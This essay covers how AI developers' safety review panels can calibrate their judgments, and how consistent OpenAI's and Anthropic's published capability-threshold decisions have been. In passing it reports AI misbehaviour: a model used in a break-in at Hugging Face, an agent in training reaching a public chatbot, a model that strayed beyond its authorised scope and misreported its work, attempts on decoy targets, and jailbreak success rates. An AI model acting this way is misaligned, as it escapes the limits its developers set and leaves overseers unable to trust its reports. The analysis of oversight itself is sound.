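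Experimenters who tested the parts of the training separately found some support for this worry. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, especially with feedback. Instruction in the standards improved agreement between raters but did not further improve their accuracy. A review body should therefore spend most of the session judging cases and getting feedback, and less explaining the criteria.

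Many of the trainees in this research were students with little experience of rating anyone. Researchers have also tried the method with professionals. For example, *Frame-of-Reference Training* (Newman, Brodsky and colleagues, 2016) describes its use with 21 Harvard Medical School faculty members who were new to rating their colleagues' teaching.

### Judging twice

When members write their scores on a whiteboard, a senior member's view can sway the others. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping answers anonymous. Members judge privately, a coordinator sends everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and members judge again. In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was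 about a hundred times the lowest at first, and about twice the lowest after five rounds.

Closer agreement doesn't mean better answers, so later researchers compared the accuracy of different methods. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed this research in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results are only a rough guide to how experts would do on a complicated file.

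In the hospital example, C would learn that the other four had added three points for internet access, and why. C might then raise the score. But if C had noticed that the hospitals' own networks block the agent's outgoing traffic, the others might move towards C instead. The coordinator should therefore send reasons as well as scores, because sending scores alone mostly puts pressure on whoever is furthest from the middle. The case log should keep the scores from both rounds.

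A review body can combine Delphi with the mediating assessments protocol by having members judge each criterion twice before they discuss the decision as a whole. The extra round would add little work if the body reviews only one grave case a year.

### Scoring a probability

Group methods can bring reviewers together around the wrong number. To find out whether their probabilities are any good, someone has to compare them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a reviewer gives event *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then over *N* events

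Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose two reviewers forecast the results of four tests that the company has not yet run.

| Will this happen? | Reviewer F | Reviewer G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into at least 5 of 20 test networks | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| Outside testers find a way around its refusals within two weeks | 60% | 10% | Yes |
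| Monitoring misses more than 1 in 20 staged attacks | 20% | 5% | No |
| The agent tries to turn off its own logging | 30% | 5% | No |

F's score is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.095. G was closer to the truth on three of the four questions, but G's confident mistake about the refusals raised the score to 0.204, more than twice as bad as F's. A review body has good reason to want that penalty, because a reviewer who is sure that a safeguard will hold is likely to approve weaker backup protection.

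Reviewers can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true probability is *q* and a reviewer says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

A well-calibrated reviewer can still be no help in telling strong safeguards from weak ones. If 30% of safeguards fail their tests, a reviewer who gives every safeguard a 30% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another reviewer might give 40% of the safeguards a 60% chance of failing and the rest a 10% chance. If both figures are right, this reviewer is equally well calibrated but scores 0.15. Forecasters call the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones *resolution*.

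### What an hour of training did

The strongest evidence that people can learn to estimate probabilities better comes from four tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The community wanted to improve its analysis after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

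The Good Judgment Project, the university team that won, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to less than an hour of training in how to start from base rates, average independent estimates and adjust for new evidence in proportion to its strength. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trained group's Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than the untrained group's in the four years. (The abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%.) A 10% gain would turn a score of 0.20 into 0.18. That is a modest improvement, but worthwhile for so little training, and trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament.

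Trained forecasters who said they had used comparison classes when explaining their answers tended to be more accurate. They chose which principles to cite, so this doesn't prove that comparison classes made them more accurate, but it fits with the case for the outside view. Taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve accuracy by itself, but people who made more forecasts on each question did better. Reviewers who have sat on a panel for years may therefore have learned little about probabilities unless they were regularly asked to estimate them.

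Training was only one reason the project won. *Forecasting Tournaments* also credits teamwork, prediction markets, teams of the best forecasters and better formulas for combining forecasts. A company with six reviewers can't copy all of this, but it can easily copy the training.

### Giving better forecasters more weight

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed what is now called the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. Over 20 questions, the true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest number about once, between the lowest and middle numbers about nine times, between the middle and highest about nine times, and above the highest about once.

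The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's actual record would be if the stated probabilities were right. Let *sⱼ* be the share of true values that fell in each of the four ranges, and *pⱼ* the shares expected, which are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The method calculates

2*N* × Σ *sⱼ* ln(*sⱼ* / *pⱼ*)

and finds the probability of a figure at least that large for a perfectly calibrated expert, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with 1, 8, 10 and 1 true values in the four ranges gets a calibration score of about 0.97. An expert with five in each, who was therefore surprised by half the answers, gets about 0.0001.

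An expert could stay calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, but an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. In the example, the second expert would still get almost no weight even with an information score twice the first expert's.

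Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 expert studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They calculated weights from 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration and information, the weighted panels beat panels that counted everyone equally in 26 of the 33 studies. The equally weighted panels were better calibrated on the held-back questions, but the weighted panels scored higher on the combined measure because their ranges were much narrower.

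That matters to a review body, because a narrow range that misses a disaster could be much worse than a wide one that includes it. Robert Clemen had earlier criticised the method's supporters for judging the weights on the same questions that produced them. When he tested the weights on held-back questions from a smaller set of studies, he found no statistically clear advantage over equal weights. A review body with ten test questions and six members would have even less basis for weighting its members differently. It would do better to show each member their own scores and keep weighting their judgments equally.

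### Questions a review body could use

All of these methods need questions whose answers will be known soon. AI developers have plenty, because they run many tests before a release. Reviewers could forecast a model's score on an evaluation, how long outside testers will take to defeat a safeguard, or what share of staged attacks the monitors will catch. After release, they could forecast how many accounts the company will block for misuse in the first month. The company could also give them the file on an older model they have never seen and ask them to predict its test results.

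The organiser has to word each question so that two people would agree on the answer. "Will testers get a complete working exploit from the agent by 1 June?" is much better than "Will the safeguards work?" Reviewers who can affect a result, for example by choosing how many testers to hire, shouldn't forecast it.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, 20 questions per release would give each reviewer about 66 scored forecasts a year, compared with one or two grave decisions that might never be shown to be right or wrong. Forecasts about the same model are related, so the 66 provide less information than 66 independent forecasts would. If a model turns out to be much more capable than anyone expected, most of the forecasts about it will be wrong.

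### Could practice make judgments worse?

An exercise may lead reviewers to share a mistake. Suppose that before an exercise their scores have a bias of 1 and noise of 2, for a mean squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. If the discussion halves the noise but a persuasive member doubles the bias, the error is still 2² + 1² = 5. Measures of agreement such as kappa would show an improvement, because the reviewers would agree far more, but their scores would be no more accurate.

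The company can guard against this by including cases with known answers, such as a real incident with the names and details changed. If the panel's average moves away from the right answer after discussion, the discussion made the panel less accurate. The company can also ask outsiders, who are less likely to share its assumptions, to judge the same cases. But there are no known answers to questions of values, or for dangers that no one has yet seen, so shared mistakes are most likely in these cases and hardest for the company to detect.

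People may also behave differently when nothing is at stake. English ethics committees seem to have done so in the Shared Ethical Debate exercises, where some raised far more points than usual. An invented file also tends to be tidier than a real one, with fewer contradictory test results, and no product manager is waiting for the decision.

An organiser can add some of this back by having one test contradict another, delivering the file late, or asking a senior colleague to argue for release. It would be more realistic still to slip an invented case secretly into ordinary business, as the WHEAT researchers did with a real protocol. That could work for a company with hundreds of submissions a year, but hardly for a frontier model, because the reviewers would know that no such model existed. For the most serious cases, an exercise is therefore better at showing how reviewers interpret the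 criteria than how they will behave when refusal would cost the company billions.

The hardest problem is that skill at forecasting next month's tests may not carry over to rare disasters, and the Brier score can barely measure whether it does. By the formula above, a reviewer who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% receives an average penalty of only (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081, although the estimate is ten times too low. The penalty for saying 50% when the true probability is 60% is 0.01, more than 100 times as large.

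Reviewers can partly get around this by dividing the disaster into steps, as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks. Suppose an attacker must defeat the model's refusals (20%), escape the monitors (5%) and then get past the target's defences (10%). If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the combined chance is 0.1%. The company can test the first two figures, and reviewers who have predicted the results of such tests well deserve more trust. But it can't check the last figure, or whether the reviewers missed another route to the same disaster. A good forecasting record is therefore much better evidence that a reviewer understands the safeguards than that they know the chance of catastrophe.

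### Safety drills at AI developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, said that the Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills, with at least one a year recommended. The company wanted to practise its emergency responses to build "muscle memory" and to learn how well they would withstand pressure from its own business and culture.

In one of the document's two example scenarios, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that hacking ability will reach the Critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. The advisory group and the chief executive accept the evidence, development stops until safeguards are ready, and the board doesn't intervene. This shows how the procedure should run when everyone agrees. A calibration exercise would need harder versions, for instance one in which the forecast depends on a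 single test and half the group doubts it.

OpenAI dropped this priority in April 2025. In the change log for version 2, under "Deprioritize safety drills", the company explained that it was turning to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its safeguards, and to assessing how well those safeguards work. OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of any drill, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisory group held one in the 16 months between the two versions.

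Red-teaming is probably better than an annual drill at finding weak safeguards, but a drill can test the people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough, which red-teaming doesn't do. OpenAI has since described an incident response plan in its Frontier Governance Framework, with procedures for judging how severe an incident is and telling the right teams. The company may also hold a retrospective, but staff can learn from that only after something has gone wrong.

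Other organisations hold exercises that overlap with the ones described here. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, provides for periodic workshops in which experts, some from outside the company, look for new ways that a model could cause a catastrophe. Staff then design tests for the threats the experts find. These workshops could supply good invented cases, but their stated purpose is to discover threats, and the quoted procedure has no step for comparing how reviewers would decide. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led a tabletop exercise in which officials and company staff practised responding to an AI security incident, whereas a deployment review takes place before anything has happened.

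A company could have its reviewers tested by internal auditors, who report to the board and have no product to release. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at frontier developers yet cover governance, which includes release decisions and the power to override them. They expect audits of governance to cost less than audits of models and to stay valid for longer. Auditors could write the invented cases, keep the answers from product teams and tell the board how much the reviewers disagreed. They should probably leave out names, since reviewers who fear for their positions will give the answer they think the auditor wants.

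## How consistent have AI developers' own threshold decisions been?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several threshold decisions, usually in a system card, the safety document released with a new model. These decisions are too few to calculate a rate of disagreement. But most include a date, a criterion and a stated reason, so readers can compare decisions and ask why they differ.

| Date | Model | Question | Evidence cited | How the company handled doubt | Outcome |
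|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could it help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction? | Growing weapons-related knowledge in tests | Treated the threshold as reached because it could not rule it out | Released with stronger safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology? | No definitive evidence | Treated as High, as a precaution | Released with stronger safeguards |
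| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity? | No definitive evidence | Treated as High, as a precaution | Released with stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Could it fully automate entry-level AI research? | Partly subjective assessments | Found the threshold not reached, but wrote a risk report anyway | Released |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Had it reached a lower or a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons? | Significant help to well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards | Treated the lower threshold as reached, but not the higher | Released with safeguards |
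| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity? | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Could not rule it out | OpenAI paused some internal work |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity? | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Declared it reached | Released on 3 September, with advanced hacking features for a few testers |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | The same two weapons thresholds | Anthropic's own assessment | Same answers as for Mythos 5 | Released |
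| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Did it meet OpenAI's safety standards? | Shortfalls in staying within authorised tasks and in reporting its work | Wanted more time | Held back |

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back, and neither it nor Anthropic appears to have announced a threshold finding for a new model since September. More recent decisions concern training. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. OpenAI said it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

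### When tests could not settle the question

Tests neither proved nor ruled out a dangerous capability in ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and OpenAI treated each model as though it had reached the threshold. OpenAI itself pointed to this continuity in August 2026, when it compared its steps on Astra with those it took in June 2025 as its models neared the High level in biology.

Following the default was a much greater burden for OpenAI the third time. For the first two models, OpenAI had to add safeguards to a release, but for Astra it had to stop internal work that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. Following a default is stronger evidence of consistency when doing so is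 burdensome.

Three out of three is a short record. By the method used earlier for clean releases, it is compatible with a company departing from the default up to 63% of the time. Outsiders also hear about unresolved evidence mainly when a company chooses caution. If a panel had doubts about a model but decided it fell below the threshold, the public would see an ordinary release. For example, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, but its August announcement doesn't give its degree of confidence.

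Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 are harder to reconcile, because version 2.2 of its policy governed both. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards. For Opus 4.6, it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like, yet it determined that the model had not crossed the threshold.

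Anthropic attributes the difference to the facts, since it thought it could still rule out the capability in the second case. But an outsider can't tell whether the evidence was really stronger or the reviewers tolerated more doubt. Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. The report covered much of the same ground, so Anthropic treated the two models more alike in practice than its findings suggest. Whether a model is found to cross the threshold still matters, because a company can drop a voluntary report more easily than a required one.

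Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 are the best-matched pair in the table. Anthropic judged them against the same two thresholds within a few months of each other and reached the same answers. The higher threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 acknowledged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, so "significant" help was evidently not enough to cross that threshold. A later panel would need to know how much more help was required.

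### OpenAI's decisions after the Hugging Face break-in

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model behind the July break-in because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

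On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until OpenAI had the right safeguards in place. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

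OpenAI assessed Astra's capabilities using the definition of Critical from its 2025 framework, which it had written long before the review and did not change during it. But the framework still had no safeguards standard for a Critical model, so OpenAI defined new security requirements during the review, worked to meet them, and then judged for itself that the result reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

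A company facing its first model at a new level can hardly avoid some of this, and most of OpenAI's changes made its practice stricter. OpenAI also published results from its jailbreak tests, in which 41% of requests got through with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% with Astra.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the same hacking evaluation, with decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never tried. Astra's result is more reassuring if OpenAI ran many tests, just as a run of clean releases is more reassuring if it is long.

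OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was courting customers who would use its models to prevent cyberattacks, and saw these sales as a critical source of revenue. But it also accepted safeguards that could hurt it commercially. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt customers' work, including work unrelated to security.

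### Where is the line for Critical?

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. It can also reach that level by planning and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI described expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in one hardened browser and one hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Astra also found two unknown flaws during a test built from 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. OpenAI may have had other evidence, but these examples suggest it read "many" cautiously. If a later model did the same and OpenAI called it High, the company would have to explain what had changed.

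It is unclear whether OpenAI has applied the second route consistently. The Hugging Face break-in was a real attack on another company's systems, and according to Axios it involved an earlier, unreleased model other than Astra. Yet OpenAI calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical. There may be a good factual reason, such as Hugging Face's systems not counting as hardened or the attack not being novel enough.

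*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the designation, doesn't explain why the earlier model fell below the threshold. OpenAI did write that Astra had played no part in the incident, and that the production safeguards of the time would probably have prevented it. Neither point explains the decision, because the threshold concerns what a model can do with the right tools and access, and safeguards are a separate matter. A short explanation would let later reviewers apply the same test.

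### Why Astra went out and its successor did not

OpenAI released Astra and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month. The two decisions are consistent by the company's own reasons, which cite different facts about each model. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date and far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. It then found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short both in staying within scope and in reporting its work to users.

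But OpenAI has not published a pass mark for either quality. GPT-6.1 Astra might have behaved worse than Astra, or OpenAI might have raised its standards between the two decisions. OpenAI had at least one reason to raise them in September, when an agent in training gained access to a public chatbot. If it did, consistency would require it to test Astra again, since millions of people could be using a model that would no longer pass.

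OpenAI (2026) made dated corrections to Astra's system card after the release, so readers comparing the two models also need to check which version of the card they have. OpenAI corrected some health test results and rewrote the section on metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored.

### Which criteria changed, and when

| Date | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
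| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security must withstand | Eight days before it released Opus 4 under that standard |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its policy with version 3 | Two weeks after it published its finding on Opus 4.6 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies its threshold for AI research | Between its first two Risk Reports |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Shortly before its June decision on Mythos 5 |
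| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will rewrite its framework | During its review of Astra |

Anthropic announced three of its changes before the decisions they affected, as a consistent body should, but it could still have written them with a particular model in mind. The May 2025 change narrowed the security standard that protects models from theft. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from the threats it covered. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally, which made the standard easier to meet about a week before Anthropic had to meet it for a new model.

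The May 2026 revision has similar timing. Anthropic said it revised the weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". According to its chief executive, the company had had Mythos-class models since February. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit Mythos 5, and the old wording might have led to the same decision. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing whether Mythos 5 would have met the threshold under each version. Any review body that revises a criterion while a case is pending could do the same.

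The threshold had referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. In an April clarification that turned out to be important, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling its researchers' productivity. It said the substance of the policy had not significantly changed.

By autumn, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Even so, if the threshold had been based on productivity, the company would have struggled to argue that it was still below it.

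On 18 August, while its decision on Astra was pending, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach extending beyond its current framework. Two weeks later it released Astra under that framework. The announcement didn't change the definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra, but everyone involved now knew that the rules were about to change, which could make a reviewer less willing to insist on them.

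### What the critics object to

Some critics think the bigger problem is that companies remove commitments when those commitments start to constrain them. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that Anthropic, in version 3 of its policy, abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also criticised a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, because it had no binding provisions on internal deployment.

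Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility in a reply quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money. One was to withhold Mythos-class models from general release from February until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Until then, only a limited set of partners had access, for defensive work. Amodei thought the company had probably given up a significant part of its lead.

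His example of a delayed release shows that Anthropic can be cautious without a binding rule, but it is weaker evidence of consistency. Anthropic's public log describes capability thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for hacking, so outsiders have no published threshold for comparing this delay with the next one. A future panel could release a similar model immediately without breaking any promise.

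The people who apply the rules can also change. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, which owned the company's framework, in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traced the story to the Financial Times and added that OpenAI disputed it, saying the team remained. If the team did break up, OpenAI lost some of the people who knew how earlier panels had interpreted the criteria, just before its first Critical decision.

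### What outside reviewers said about Anthropic's reasoning

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. It accepts no payment for this, though developers give it access to models. The first assessment, a practice run in October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own researchers Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. These documents give outsiders one of the best available views of how colleagues at a developer check one another's work.

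In its next report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey and on tests so easy for current models that they could no longer measure improvement.

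Anthropic's arguments also changed during review. METR (2026) published original and updated versions of its May review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March. These reviews appeared after Anthropic had published its conclusions, so they could improve the written reasons without influencing the original decision.

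Anthropic has since revised some of its own ratings. In its second Risk Report, in August 2026, it raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also downgraded its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its bioweapon classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, had been off for some contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) puts the gap at eleven months and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic made this correction openly and in response to newly discovered facts, as a review body should when it corrects a mistaken precedent.

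METR reviewed two parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

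The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went much deeper. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and its reviewer can agree on the overall level of risk and still differ on whether a model has crossed a threshold, much as ethics committees reach the same outcome for different reasons. The difference matters because the threshold, not the overall view, should trigger the next precaution. METR also thought the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

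METR spent about eleven weeks studying the acceleration and estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

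The figures don't show whether the threshold has been reached, partly because Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of progress between 2018 and 2024, whereas METR compared recent progress with a later period. METR also cautioned that the speed-up might be confined to well-specified tasks. But the interval includes 2, so it can hardly rule out a doubling. If Anthropic applied the default it used for Opus 4, it would treat the threshold as reached until better evidence showed otherwise.

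Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

### What outsiders cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that METR and Anthropic disagree about the threshold, but can't examine the evidence to decide who is right.

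Disagreement inside the companies is even harder to observe, because their public statements don't show how divided the decision-makers were. OpenAI's announcements don't report any Safety Advisory Group vote on Astra, or whether anyone wanted to release it later or not at all. Anthropic's log gives its determination on Opus 4.6, but not how many of those involved agreed with it.

Outsiders also miss proposals that teams withdrew or never submitted, and some decisions about internal use. For example, METR described two unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between August and October. Anthropic's August report covers the period only to 15 July, so it does not include decisions about using these models inside the company.

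Nobody has published what a second panel would have decided on any of these models. METR's reviews come closest, but METR was judging Anthropic's argument, not independently deciding whether to release a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. A more direct test would be to have outside reviewers record their own threshold finding and recommendation before the company decides, and to publish both alongside the company's decision.
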